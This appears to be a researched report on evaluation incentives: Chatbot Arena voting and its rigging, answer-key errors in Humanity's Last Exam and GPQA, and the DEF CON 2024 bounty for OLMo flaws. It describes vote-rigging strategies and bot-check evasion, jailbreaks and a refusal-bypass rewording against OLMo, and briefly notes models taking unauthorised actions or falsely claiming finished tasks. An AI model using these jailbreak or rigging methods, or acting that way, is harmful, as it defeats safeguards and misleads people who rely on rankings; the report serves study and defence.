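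This result is promising for supervising models that are stronger than their judges, and a developer can at least stop its models from conferring. But the training experiment used four copies of the same Llama model as participants, and copies tend to share mistakes. A shared mistake helps predict the other answers as well as a shared truth does, and Qiu and colleagues' proofs don't cover participants that coordinate on a shared mistake.

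## Chatbot Arena: votes in exchange for free use of models

Some people compare AI answers without pay. On Chatbot Arena, a website that grew out of a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, anyone can use many AI models for free. Visitors vote on the answers they get, and their votes produce one of the most widely cited rankings of language models. A company called Arena now runs the site.

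Free use of the models is a participation payment in kind. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024), in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*, consider it the main attraction for visitors. Willison (2025) describes the same bargain at Copilot Arena, a sister project that gave programmers free models in exchange for their votes and a log of how they used the software. Arena has some control over how generous the payment is. The company, then called LMArena, explained in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

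A visitor types a request, and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor then picks the better answer, calls it a tie or marks both as bad (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site reveals the models' names only after the vote. Arena uses the Bradley–Terry formula to turn the votes into a score for each model. A model that beats another 60% of the time scores about 70 points higher.

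### Why a visitor might not judge carefully

Visitors already have both answers by the time they vote. Judging the answers well can take work, such as running two programs or looking up a disputed fact, and Arena pays no bonus for it. One vote among millions has almost no effect on the ranking. Someone who came for a free answer therefore has little reason to do more than glance at the second one.

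Visitors to Chatbot Arena have little reason to vote, since they can take the answer and leave, whereas paid annotators have to submit something to get the money. This probably keeps out many careless votes. The main exception is people who click any button to find out which models they were talking to. Zhao and colleagues note that no one has studied what motivates the site's ordinary users, so nobody knows how common such people are.

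Arena weakened this protection in 2026. The site also has a direct mode, where people chat with a model of their choice and don't vote. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), the company has turned 10% of these sessions into contests between two random models since March and has counted the votes since May. People can skip the vote, but they didn't come to compare models, and clicking a button at random returns them to their chat just as quickly.

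These votes favoured whichever model was on the left. Some people may prefer the first answer they read, but we would also expect this pattern from people who click without reading. Arena added a term to its statistical model to cancel out the advantage. But if the site assigns sides at random, the votes of someone who always clicks left provide no information about which model is better, and the correction doesn't add any.

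### Three kinds of bad vote

Zhao and colleagues distinguish three kinds of bad vote. Apathetic voters don't care and choose at random. Arbitrary votes come from people who try their best on a question where neither answer is clearly better. Adversarial voters want to push a particular model up the ranking.

To see how much damage such votes could do, the researchers took 55,000 published votes on 64 models, treated them as people's true preferences, replaced some with random or adversarial votes, and tracked three of the models. When 10% of the votes were random, one model rose from 39th place to 34th, another fell from 36th to 41st, and the third stayed at 21st. When 10% were adversarial, the third model rose to 17th, and the other two rose at least seven places each.

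The random votes moved one model up and another down, apparently by chance. Chance has a large effect in a dataset this small, where the average model took part in only about 1,700 contests. The site had collected two million votes by October 2024, so random votes should disturb the full ranking much less. The simulation is a better guide to what happens to new models, since Arena can list a model after as few as 1,000 votes, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026).

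To study arbitrary votes, Zhao and colleagues recruited four computer science undergraduates who were enthusiastic about the subject and gave them unlimited time. The students compared answers to open questions, such as how to improve the education system, and judged reasoning, organisation, writing style and other qualities separately. Their agreement ranged from −0.12 to 0.27, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They barely agreed even when one answer came from GPT-3.5 and the other from the much stronger GPT-4o.

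Four students are a small sample, but the result fits the problem payers have with contested preferences, where disagreement doesn't show that someone was careless. Zhao and colleagues also don't consider arbitrary votes worthless. If people are split on which of two models gives better advice about schools, the models may be about equally good at it, and a ranking should reflect that.

### Coin flips and one-sided votes

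Suppose 60% of careful people prefer model A to model B. If a share *x* of all voters flip a coin instead, A's share of the vote becomes

0.6(1 − *x*) + 0.5*x* = 0.5 + 0.1(1 − *x*)

A stays ahead as long as some voters are careful. If the same share of voters, *x*, always choose B instead, A gets only 0.6(1 − *x*) of the votes and falls behind once *x* exceeds one sixth.

| Share of bad votes | A's vote if they are coin flips | A's vote if they all go to B |
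|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60% | 60% |
| 10% | 59% | 54% |
| 20% | 58% | 48% |
| 30% | 57% | 42% |
| 50% | 55% | 30% |

Arena can make up for coin flips by collecting more votes. Measuring A's smaller lead equally well takes 1/(1 − *x*)² times as many, which is 23% more if a tenth of votes are coin flips and four times as many if half are. More votes don't help against one-sided voting, because they only make the wrong order look more certain. Close contests are also much easier to overturn. If careful people prefer A by 52% to 48%, one-sided votes reverse the result once they exceed 4% of the total.

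Random votes can also change the order of models if they make up a larger share of some models' votes than others'. Suppose careful voters prefer model A to model C 60% of the time, and prefer model B to C 58% of the time. If 30% of the votes on A are random and none of the votes on B are, A's win rate against C falls to 57%, below B's. This could happen if one model gets a larger share of its votes from interrupted chats.

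Careless voters, though, probably pick the answer that looks more thorough, because that is easier than choosing at random. In *Does style matter?* (2024), LMSYS, the research group that then ran the site, reported that the ranking changed when it adjusted for the answers' length and formatting. The group wanted to know why GPT-4o-mini, a small model, ranked so high and Claude so low. Arena still offers this kind of adjustment, but it can correct only for features that someone has thought to measure. It also can't distinguish a visitor who skimmed from one who read both answers and found the tidier one more useful.

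### How many votes it would take to rig the ranking

Two research teams estimated in 2025 how many dishonest votes it would take to change a model's rank. Both ran their simulations on about 1.7 million old votes, so they didn't affect the live ranking. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried eight one-place moves among the top five models, and six took fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the fifth-placed model to first took 3,127 votes. Models near the bottom, which had fewer genuine votes, were easier to move. Raising the model in 129th place by four places took 381 votes.

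These totals count only votes in contests that appeared to involve the promoted model. Because any one model rarely appears, the cheat would have needed to take part in about 206,000 contests to move the fifth-placed model to first. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, counted every contest and found a much more efficient strategy. It raised models by about ten places with 20,000 votes, on the generous assumption that the cheat always knew which models were answering. They also found that a few hundred votes could be enough for a smaller gain.

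Huang and colleagues estimated that rigging an undefended site would cost around $440, nearly all of it for preparation. Arena already had some defences, including bot detection, and was adding others with the team's help. The researchers recommended requiring logins, limiting how much each account can do, and adding tests that are hard for bots. They also suggested ignoring requests that someone has already used, and estimated that this would cost a cheat about $2.20 per contest. At that price, moving a model from fifth place to first would cost about $450,000, which would stop a hobbyist, but a large AI company could easily afford it. The researchers acknowledge that it is almost impossible to stop someone rich enough to hire a crowd of real people.

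Statistical checks on the votes helped less. Huang and colleagues tested a method that flags people whose choices differ from those of ordinary voters, but it missed simulated cheats who imitated ordinary voters. Min and colleagues tried discarding votes for a model whose rating gave it less than a 30% chance of winning, but their best vote-rigging strategies still raised a model six or seven places. This rule also discards honest votes. In a pairing where the favourite wins 75% of the time, it would discard a quarter of the votes and make the favourite appear to win every time.

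Arena told Huang's team that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its ranking. That is only mildly reassuring, because votes from someone who imitates ordinary voters well would look normal. In October 2024, Zhao and colleagues got automated votes past the site's bot checks, though they voted only for ties to avoid affecting the results. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) points out that a developer with a model in testing has a further advantage, because Arena tells it when the test begins and the model's code name.

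The problem remains in late 2026. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that rankings based on Arena's data could be manipulated through dishonest votes, the choice of which models to enter, and the choice of questions. It used a smaller dataset than the full ranking does and assumed that dishonest voters could identify the models, so moving a model on the main leaderboard would take more votes than in the study.

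### Arena's filters and finances in late 2026

Arena has added several filters since these studies. In July 2025, it strengthened one that discards surplus copies of very common requests, which removes about 10% of all votes. Another removes conversations in which someone tried to find out a model's identity, which make up less than 4% of the total. Neither filter detects a visitor who asks an original question and then clicks at random.

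In September 2025, Arena added a filter that removes the votes of people with statistically unusual voting patterns, whose choices it describes as "arbitrary" (Zhao and colleagues would call them apathetic). Arena has not said how many votes this removes, but it may not be many, because most people probably vote too rarely for the site to judge them. In LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, about 70% of votes were the first in their session, so the average session had only about 1.4 votes. If a careful visitor sides with the higher-ranked model 60% of the time, Arena would need about 210 votes from each person to catch 90% of those who vote at random while wrongly excluding only 5% of careful visitors.

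In January 2026, Arena began applying its filters more consistently and found that the rankings hardly changed. This suggests that the votes the filters catch weren't doing much harm, but it provides little evidence about the votes they miss.

Manipulating the ranking has become more tempting because more money depends on it. Arena sells evaluations to AI developers, including those it ranks, and *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reported in June that this business was bringing in $100 million a year. In October, investors valued the company at $3.1 billion, up from $1.7 billion in January, according to *AI Evaluation Platform Arena Raised a $200 Million Series B* (2026). Arena can now afford better checks, but it also has a commercial reason to keep voting easy, because it needs many votes to sell its evaluations and every extra check drives some visitors away.

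Some of Arena's newer rankings depend less on votes. Agent Arena, which opened in June 2026, ranks models on longer tasks, using signs such as whether people download the finished file, ask for another attempt or correct the model. In October, Arena added an Alignment Index, which measures how often models take unauthorised actions, attribute things to the wrong source or falsely claim to have finished a task.

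Free use of the models gives visitors much more reason to be careful about what they download or correct than about how they vote. A visitor who wants a working spreadsheet has a good reason to reject a broken one, even if they don't care about Arena's ranking. But visitors will reject only the faults they notice, and someone who asks a model to write a program because they can't code may download one with a serious security hole without noticing.

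## Humanity's Last Exam: prizes for questions that models get wrong

Unlike Arena, where visitors decide which answer is better, most benchmarks mark a model's answers against a key, so their scores depend on the people who write the questions and the key. To create Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, asked experts around the world in late 2024 for questions that the best AI models couldn't answer. Those models already scored above 90% on MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, so MMLU was a poor way to tell them apart. HLE covers more than a hundred subjects, and one question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports.

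### What the organisers paid for

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a prize pool of $500,000. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 questions they judged best and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper, which *Nature* published as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The first public release had 3,000 questions, so at least 2,450 of them won no money. The main reward for writing those was co-authorship, which may well be worth more than $500 to a young academic.

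Writers submitted a question, a short answer and a worked solution. Several leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, then tried the question. A person reviewed an exact-answer question only if every model got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question only if the models did worse on average than random guessing.

The organisers logged more than 70,000 attempts, which produced about 13,000 questions that the models got wrong. Reviewers and organisers cut these to 6,000 candidates and then to the 3,000 in the first release. After further corrections, the public set fell to 2,500 questions. The organisers also keep a private set to detect models that have memorised the public one.

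The model filter saved reviewers a lot of work by rejecting about four fifths of the attempts before a human saw them. But writers could change a question and try again. The organisers encouraged them to do this when a model had reached the right answer through bad reasoning, for example by adding more answer options. A writer who keeps adjusting a question until every model fails may make it harder, or may just make it ambiguous.

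The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose questions from their own fields. They were told to check that each question was precise, unambiguous, hard to look up and usually at graduate level or above. They did not have to verify the writer's solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, which it often would for a research-level problem. A question could therefore enter the exam even if nobody except its writer had worked out the answer.

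### How a difficulty filter collects wrong answers

A model can fail a question because the question is too hard or because the answer key is wrong, and the filter keeps the question in either case. Suppose writers submit 1,000 questions, 10% of which have wrong keys, and the models fail 15% of the sound questions. The models are also marked wrong on 98% of the questions with wrong keys, because they rarely make the same mistake as the writer.

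| Invented example | Submitted | Get past the models |
|---|---|---|
| Sound questions | 900 | 135 |
| Questions with wrong keys | 100 | 98 |
| Share with wrong keys | 10% | 42% |

A question with a wrong answer key is more than six times as likely to pass as a sound one. This favors uninformed contributors, who only have to make a mistake, over experts, who have to find something the models really can't do. To bring the share of wrong keys back down to 10%, reviewers would have to reject 83 of the 98 questions with wrong keys without losing any of the sound ones.

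The problem gets worse as models improve. If models failed only 5% of sound questions, 45 sound questions would pass the filter along with the same 98 that have wrong answer keys, so 69% of the questions that passed would have wrong keys.

The general formula is

θ = π·*c*/*f*

where π is the share of wrong keys among all submissions, *c* is the share of wrong keys that pass the filter, *f* is the share of all submissions that pass, and θ is the share of wrong keys among those that pass. In the first example, 0.10 × 0.98 / 0.233 gives 0.42.

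The formula comes from *Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026), which measured the effect in image recognition. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, has 50,000 validation images that people have relabelled twice, so Guo could filter them and count the wrong labels that got through. By the more thorough relabelling, 11% of the original labels were wrong. Among the images that one common model misclassified, 28% had wrong labels, and among the 1,892 that all 66 models in the main test misclassified, 61% did. Someone building a hard test wants correctly labelled pictures of a single object in which no model named anything that was there, but only 11% of the 1,892 were like that.

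Human selection may be able to undo the damage. ImageNet-A is a published set of hard images for which people picked out clear pictures after models had failed on them. Guo estimates that about 10% of its labels are wrong, which is no worse than ImageNet as a whole. ImageNet-A's filter may be part of the reason, because it let models choose among only 200 of the 1,000 categories, and Guo found that such filters collect fewer wrong labels than their strictness would suggest. In ImageNet-Hard, another published set of hard images, 32% of the images taken from ImageNet had no correct label. Human selection may work less well for HLE than for images, which a person can check at a glance, because HLE's reviewers had five minutes for questions that may take a specialist hours.

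### What the audits found

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a nonprofit that builds AI tools for scientists, checked HLE's biology and chemistry questions against published research. It used human reviewers and AI, and concluded that about 29% of the answers were wrong or misleading, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. It also released a smaller set of questions that passed its checks.

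The organisers had already been looking for errors. They recruited students from leading American universities to fully solve two samples of 200 questions. The first sample revealed warning signs, such as open-ended questions and writers whose submissions reviewers seldom accepted, and the organisers removed or revised similar questions before drawing the second. They also paid outsiders to report serious errors until 21 March 2025. Under the rules in Scale AI's announcement, only the first person to report an error could earn a reward, typos didn't count, and anyone who posted an error publicly was disqualified. The last rule protected the exam's secrecy but discouraged people from publicly checking one another's reports.

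After this work, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with the answer key 15.4% of the time on the public set. In response to FutureHouse, they also had several experts review a set of biology, chemistry and health questions and gave the question writers a chance to reply. The disagreement rate for that set was about 18%. It would have been 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if one dissenting expert had been enough to count a question as bad.

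Their main argument is that a single reviewer can easily be wrong. In several cases, one reviewer confirmed the writer's answer using a decades-old paper or a basic concept that the others had missed. HLE also accepts questions based on unpublished research, which nobody can check in the literature, and some multiple-choice questions ask only for the most plausible option. These are good reasons to think that 29% is somewhat too high. But the writers had a co-authorship and perhaps a prize to defend, so a process that lets them argue for their answers may produce a rate that is too low.

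The largest audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), came from the Chinese technology company Alibaba in February 2026 and covered all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged the question, the answer and the worked solution separately, several AI models tried each question eight times, and in-house reviewers made the final decision. The reviewers passed 668 questions unchanged. Two outside teams then independently proposed repairs to the rest, and the in-house reviewers chose or combined them. The result was 1,143 revised questions and 689 whose validity remained uncertain.

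The share of the exam that was wrong is probably below 73%. Many revisions corrected the worked solution, which does not affect a model's score, or the notation. The 689 uncertain questions include many that the team lacked the expertise to judge, because it attempted repairs only in mathematics, physics, chemistry, biomedicine and computer science. The score changes in the study give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. For most of the models, the gain on the whole exam was about 26% of the gain on the questions whose wording or answer had changed, so those questions probably made up about 26% of the exam.

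Some of the revisions are also debatable. One HLE question was about speculative decoding, a way to speed up a language model by having a second model draft text for it to accept or reject. The task was to say how often the first model accepts the draft if the two models are identical. The question writer's answer was "almost always", because graphics chips round numbers differently when drafting and when checking. Zhai and colleagues changed the answer to "always", which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has watched the system run might still prefer the original. Other errors are less debatable, such as an answer key that placed the damage behind a complete eye-muscle palsy in the wrong part of the brain.

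The physics audit came out of research on whether AI models can find mistakes in one another's reasoning. For *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) needed physics questions with reliable answer keys. They kept those that had no images, asked for an exact answer and required several steps of reasoning, which left 99. On close review, 16 of these had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. For example, a question about metal fatigue required the solver to assume a maximum number of load cycles. The answer key was based on ten million, but one million is an equally standard choice.

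| Audit | Questions checked | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureHouse | Biology and chemistry | Answer wrong or misleading according to the literature | 29% |
| Organisers | Sample of the public set | Experts disagreed with the key after discussion | 15.4% |
| Organisers | Biology, chemistry and health | The same, with several reviewers | 18% |
| Zhai and colleagues | All 2,500 | Any flaw in the question, answer or solution | 46% revised, 28% uncertain |
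| Yeadon and colleagues | 99 physics questions | Answer incorrect or unphysical | 16% |

These figures can't be averaged, because they cover different subjects and count different things. The physics questions also weren't a random sample, and even if they had been, 16 out of 99 would be compatible with a true rate from about 10% to 25%. Still, 15% to 30% is a reasonable range for the share of HLE questions on which a good answer could be marked wrong, with biology and chemistry probably worse than physics. People with the right expertise can also settle some of the uncertain questions. Zhai and colleagues couldn't decide on most of the physics answers they hadn't passed at the first stage, while Yeadon and colleagues, most of whom work in a physics department, identified definite errors and reported them to the organisers.

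The organisers have since announced HLE-Rolling, a version they plan to update with corrections and new questions. The original remains available so that researchers can compare new scores with old ones, but it still contains mistakes.

None of the audits shows how many errors came from contributors who didn't know their subject. Most contributors were researchers, professors or people with graduate degrees, but even experts make mistakes, especially in questions designed to be as hard as possible. The filter would have selected for their errors as much as for anyone else's.

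### Model scores on the repaired questions

Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the text-only questions before and after the repairs. The table gives the results for seven of them.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40% | 48% | 19% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 47% | 20% | 50% |
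| GPT-5.2 | 33% | 43% | 14% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30% | 39% | 14% | 48% |
| Qwen3-Max | 30% | 38% | 14% | 48% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 25% | 36% | 8% | 47% |
| Grok 4.1 | 20% | 29% | 8% | 43% |

Scores on the whole exam rose by 8 to 12 percentage points, but the models stayed in the same order. The earlier HLE scores were therefore still a reasonable guide for choosing between models, though they understated how close every model was to expert knowledge.

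The repaired questions were easier for the models than the exam as a whole. GPT-5.2 got 52% of them right, compared with 43% overall. The selection effect would produce this result, because a fairly easy question can get past a difficulty filter if its answer key is wrong.

Part of the gain could come from errors in the repaired answer key. The repair process used models' earlier answers as evidence and had AI models suggest corrections, although people made the final decisions. If the reviewers sometimes adopted a wrong answer that was popular among the models, models would score points for their own mistake. Experts could measure this effect by repairing a sample of questions without seeing any AI answers and comparing the two keys.

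Wrong answer keys also made the models look more overconfident than they were. Models taking HLE must state how confident they are in each answer, and the organisers reported that models often gave wrong answers with high confidence. On the changed questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error, which measures the gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, fell from 63 to 28 after the repairs. The model had stated high confidence in many correct answers that the old key marked wrong. Models were still overconfident on the whole repaired exam, where calibration errors ranged from 32 to 63.

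Errors in the answer key matter more as models improve. A model that answers 5% of questions correctly loses little from them because it would have missed most of the affected questions anyway, while a perfect model loses every one. Yeadon and colleagues corrected 14 of the 79 physics questions in their final set, so a perfect physicist marked against the original key would be expected to score about 82%. Three models from 2026 already averaged 65% on the corrected questions. On the original exam, a model that scores well above the ceiling set by these errors has probably had access to the key, since it would have to reproduce the writers' mistakes.

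### GPQA's bonus for agreement among experts

GPQA, released in 2023, also aimed to collect very hard questions. It has 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Its writers earned bonuses when other experts in the field independently chose the same answer, and when skilled people from other fields got the question wrong despite having web access. The first condition gives writers a reason to make the answer key correct. It resembles a performance bonus for annotators, except that the writer's answer is compared with other experts' answers instead of a known one. The second condition rewards difficulty, much as HLE's model filter does.

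In the invented example, suppose two experts answer each of the 233 questions that got past the models, without seeing the key. Each expert reaches the writer's answer on 80% of the sound questions but on only 10% of those with wrong keys. Both agree with the writer on about 86 of the 135 sound questions and on one of the 98 with wrong keys. If only these questions are kept, the share with wrong keys falls from 42% to about 1%.

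Requiring both experts to agree also changes the writer's incentives. If every question that got past the models earned $100, a sound question would earn its writer an average of $15, and one with a wrong answer key would earn $98. With the expert requirement added, the averages would be $9.60 for the sound question and $0.98 for the one with the wrong key.

This assumes that the experts make mistakes independently. Wrong keys often come from misconceptions that are common in a field, and two experts who consult the same chatbot will share its errors. If both experts shared the writer's mistake on a fifth of the bad questions, about 20 of them would pass review and 19% of the final set would have wrong keys, which is still less than half the rate without the experts.

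*Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) recounts that in GPQA, experts who held or were pursuing PhDs in the relevant field agreed with the answer key 65% of the time. The figure rises to 74% after discounting clear mistakes that the experts recognised in retrospect. Skilled non-experts got 34% right after spending more than half an hour per question on average, when guessing would have given them 25%. The experts' agreement rate helps users judge how far to trust the whole set, although the remaining 35% doesn't measure the share of wrong keys, because experts also fail hard questions whose keys are correct. Many AI developers use only GPQA Diamond, the 198 questions that both experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

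GPQA's experts also answered the questions before they saw the key, which matters because a checker who starts from the supplied answer may find reasons to accept it. Yeadon and colleagues found a strong version of this effect in AI models. They asked seven models to look for errors in worked physics solutions and told them a particular answer was known to be correct. When that answer was wrong, the models reported errors in sound solutions 58 percentage points more often than when they were given the true answer. In 83% of the new reports, the supposed error was a valid step in the middle of the reasoning. People may be less suggestible, but HLE's reviewers could also see the writer's answer and solution.

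GPQA's method costs more per question because several people have to spend substantial time on each one. HLE's organisers could have limited the cost by using it only on the 2,500 finalist questions. If a second expert needed two hours per question at $50 an hour, independent answers to all of them would have cost $250,000, half of the prize pool.

Finding second experts might have been harder than paying them. Some HLE questions come from specialties so narrow that only a handful of people could answer them, and some rest on unpublished work that only the writer knows. Under GPQA's rule, the writer of such a question would often lose the bonus even if the answer key was right, because the second expert would fail too. The organisers would then have received fewer questions from the edge of human knowledge, which were the ones they most wanted. They could have paid for those questions separately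 and kept them out of the main score until someone else had confirmed the answers.

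## The 2024 DEF CON bounty for flaws in the OLMo model

In August 2024, hackers at the DEF CON conference in Las Vegas spent two days looking for flaws in OLMo, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a research nonprofit. According to *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024), 495 people took part, filed 200 reports and earned a total of $7,400 from a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives a slightly higher total of $7,850, paid to 48 people. By that count, about nine in ten participants earned nothing.

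Participants at DEF CON had to show that Ai2's description of OLMo was wrong, so a model failure was worth little by itself, whereas question writers for Humanity's Last Exam had to make models fail. AI Village, the volunteer group that ran the DEF CON event, had taken a simpler approach in 2023, asking people for single examples of bad behaviour. In *Generative Red Team 3*, the organisers concede that the 2023 contest uncovered no unknown flaws.

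The description was a model card, a document that sets out what a model is for and how well it does on tests. Following *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024), the organisers defined a flaw as any unexpected behaviour outside the intent and scope set by the developer. Staff from Ai2 and the UL Research Institutes, a safety research organisation, judged the reports. They had deliberately written a card that claimed too much and left out a lot, so there was plenty to find. They paid the full bounty for any report that gave them a reason to change the card.

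### Why one bad answer proves little

Language models make mistakes, and a model card may already state how often. The organisers point out in AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* that if a model behaves well 99% of the time, a person needs about 100 attempts to find a failure. OLMo's nominal refusal rate for malicious requests was only 90%. If every participant had tried ten such requests, together they would have collected roughly 500 bad answers without contradicting the card.

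Cattell and colleagues compare this to a spam filter. A report that the filter missed one email is almost useless to the filter's maker, and even reports of thousands of missed emails may change little. But a report describing an easy way to get any email past the filter is valuable.

To show that a model performs worse than its model card claims, a participant needs enough different prompts to rule out chance. Suppose OLMo refuses only 70% of the prompts a participant tries in some category. The last column below gives the probability that a model with a true refusal rate of 90% would do at least that badly.

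| Different prompts | Failures expected at 90% refusal | Failures expected at 70% refusal | Chance of the higher number by luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 3 | 7% |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | 1% |
| 50 | 5 | 15 | 0.007% |
| 100 | 10 | 30 | under 0.00001% |

A report based on 20 prompts can look convincing even when its result is due to chance. If 200 people each tested 20 prompts on a model that performed exactly as well as its model card stated, about two of them would still see six or more failures, and those two would be the most likely to file a report. Running the same prompt many times doesn't solve this, because it shows how reliably that prompt works but gives little information about similar prompts.

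Cattell and colleagues accept that some failures matter even if they happen once. They describe a range from incidents that a developer can't tolerate at all, which would include a usable weapon design, to ones that matter only in enormous numbers. The demand for statistics made sense for OLMo because it was weaker than the leading models of the time and its model card mostly made claims about rates.

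### How the judges sorted 200 reports

The judges graded each report on three things:

- **Significance.** Does the report describe a violation of the model card that calls for a change to the card or the model?
- **Evidence.** Did the participant collect enough data, choose it soundly and draw a conclusion that it supports?
- **Consistency.** McGregor and colleagues describe this as whether the behaviour violates the documentation. The version that participants saw, AI Village's *Rubric*, asks whether a published evaluation already covers the case.

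The published version of the third criterion favoured new information. Ai2 had tested OLMo on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests whose cybercrime questions cover hacking, malware and CAPTCHAs (puzzles that websites use to block bots). Someone who argued that OLMo readily wrote malware would be disputing an existing result, and would face a higher standard of proof than someone who documented a type of cybercrime that HarmBench left out.

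The organisers wrote the rubric partly because they feared being swamped with reports. McGregor and colleagues liken judging a report to a small peer review, and they couldn't do 200 full reviews, so they did the easiest checks first and fully reviewed only the reports that passed. The judges returned most reports at the first stage because the flaw was insignificant. The most common reason was that the participant had shown one example of a kind of failure the judges already knew about. The judges had standard replies for these cases and wrote individual ones for reports that got further.

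Harmfulness was often hard to judge. It could depend on the user's purpose or on the country, since some depictions of religious figures are taboo in one culture and welcome in another. The judges consulted legal experts and had to find out whether a chemical formula was for something dangerous. After the first day they accepted only reports in English, because they had struggled to grade answers in Japanese and Korean. In CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024), visiting researchers describe judges who worked all weekend to read every report by hand.

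While reading so many reports, the judges also found a mistake in the event's setup. A second model, WildGuard, screened for harmful requests. When it detected one, the system only asked OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, although it could have inserted a refusal itself. This made OLMo easier to jailbreak than the judges had expected, which probably increased the number of jailbreak reports. Although collecting many weak reports is an expensive way to find a wrong setting, they can be useful when someone looks for patterns across them.

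### The $50 tier

After half a day of judging, the organisers raised the award for a report that required a change to the card from $50 to $500. They also added a $50 award for a single prompt that produced a violation. They wanted to encourage newcomers, who could find a bad answer but needed more time to build an argument around it.

The judges then went back over every report and paid more than 20 small bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues write that the new tier "opened the floodgates" to single jailbreaks that people could mass-produce. At the end of the first day, they stopped paying $50 for these. A jailbreak could still earn $500 if the participant showed a more general failure.

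The entry condition explains the large number of submissions. Suppose a participant has a working trick and can apply it to a new request in five minutes. At $50 each, these variations bring in $600 an hour. A systematic report that takes ten hours and has an even chance of earning $500 brings in $25 an hour on average. Someone who cared only about money would keep submitting variations as long as the judges paid for them.

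The judges could instead have paid $50 once for each new trick, or set a maximum per person. Either rule would have rewarded a newcomer's first find but paid nothing for the twentieth variation. McGregor and colleagues now recommend a similar approach, in which single examples are recognised but with limits. The direct cost of their mistake was small, since 20 payments of $50 come to a tenth of the prize pool. The bigger loss was the judges' time. The paper doesn't break down the 200 reports by day or type, so it is unclear how far the share of valid reports fell.

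### How one participant learned what counted

McGregor and colleagues follow a participant they call the security engineer, who began with single jailbreaks and earned $2,350, almost a third of all the money paid. The sum and awards match Dustin Farley's. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes himself as fairly new to AI, which he had until recently thought of as a "search engine with extra steps". It was his first DEF CON, and he missed the opening.

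The judges returned Farley's first report with an encouraging note and asked him to quote the part of the model card he thought was wrong and compare the card's failure rate with the rate he had observed. Farley went to their table and asked what a model card was. He then added nine prompts and the percentage of bad answers. By the end of the day, four of his reports had earned $50 each.

At first he was frustrated that the judges wouldn't accept single examples and that the $50 awards for jailbreaks had ended. That evening he ran into one of the judges, who explained what they were looking for. He stayed up to run 20 prompts 25 times each and filed his report at 3 a.m. The judges asked for more data. Staff from the UK's AI Safety Institute, which had supplied the testing software, showed him how to run prompts in bulk, and after another round of revisions he won his first $500. In response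 to the report, Ai2 added a note to the card that a simple change to the wording of malicious requests could cut the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%.

He won another $500 for a second systematic flaw, $350 in all for seven single examples, and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work.

By this report's definition, Farley was an uninformed contributor on Friday morning. He worked hard and knew how to attack software, but Ai2 learned almost nothing from his reports. By Saturday night he was producing evidence that changed the card. He could improve that quickly because he lacked only a few ideas about evidence, not an education in chemistry or law. A bonus alone wouldn't have been enough, since he didn't know what to do differently until the judges told him.

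McGregor and colleagues believe Farley would have given up without the early $50 payments, but also that he needed the stricter rule to improve his work. If so, the tier that filled the queue with jailbreaks also kept their most productive participant. This is plausible, but it is the judges' opinion of one man. In his own account, Farley dwells more on the feedback and how much fun he was having. Organisers could test whether small early payments keep newcomers going by offering them to a random half of newcomers.

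Farley also learned to "submit everything", reasoning that the worst the judges could do was say no. He meant everything he could reproduce and had data for, but the advice makes sense for a participant mainly because someone else has to review the reports. Another newcomer, a developer for the UK government, describes a similar experience in AI Village's *A series of firsts!*. He misunderstood what qualified, but after feedback that his report needed numbers, he added them and earned his first bounty. He had put several findings in one report and concluded that he should file them separately next time.

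### A flaw in the model card

Colin Shea-Blymyer won the prize for the best single report and described his experience for CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University. He too began with a jailbreak, and earned a bounty after the judges suggested improvements. The new rules confused him until he talked to an organiser and realised he should be attacking the model card, not the model.

OLMo's model card didn't cover legal advice, so one participant asked the model to help with laws that didn't exist. It summarised an "AI Sanitation Bill" for Nevada, with a bill number. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each one worked. The judges wanted 20, so he wrote 12 more. Ai2 then added a warning to the card that the model might accidentally give professional advice and was no substitute for a qualified person.

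This finding was more useful than another jailbreak because an honest user could run into the problem by accident. Lawyers had already filed court papers citing cases that chatbots made up. But the finding wasn't entirely new to Ai2, which had ruled out legal advice in other documentation that participants didn't see. A disclaimer also helps only the people who read it, since the model can still invent laws.

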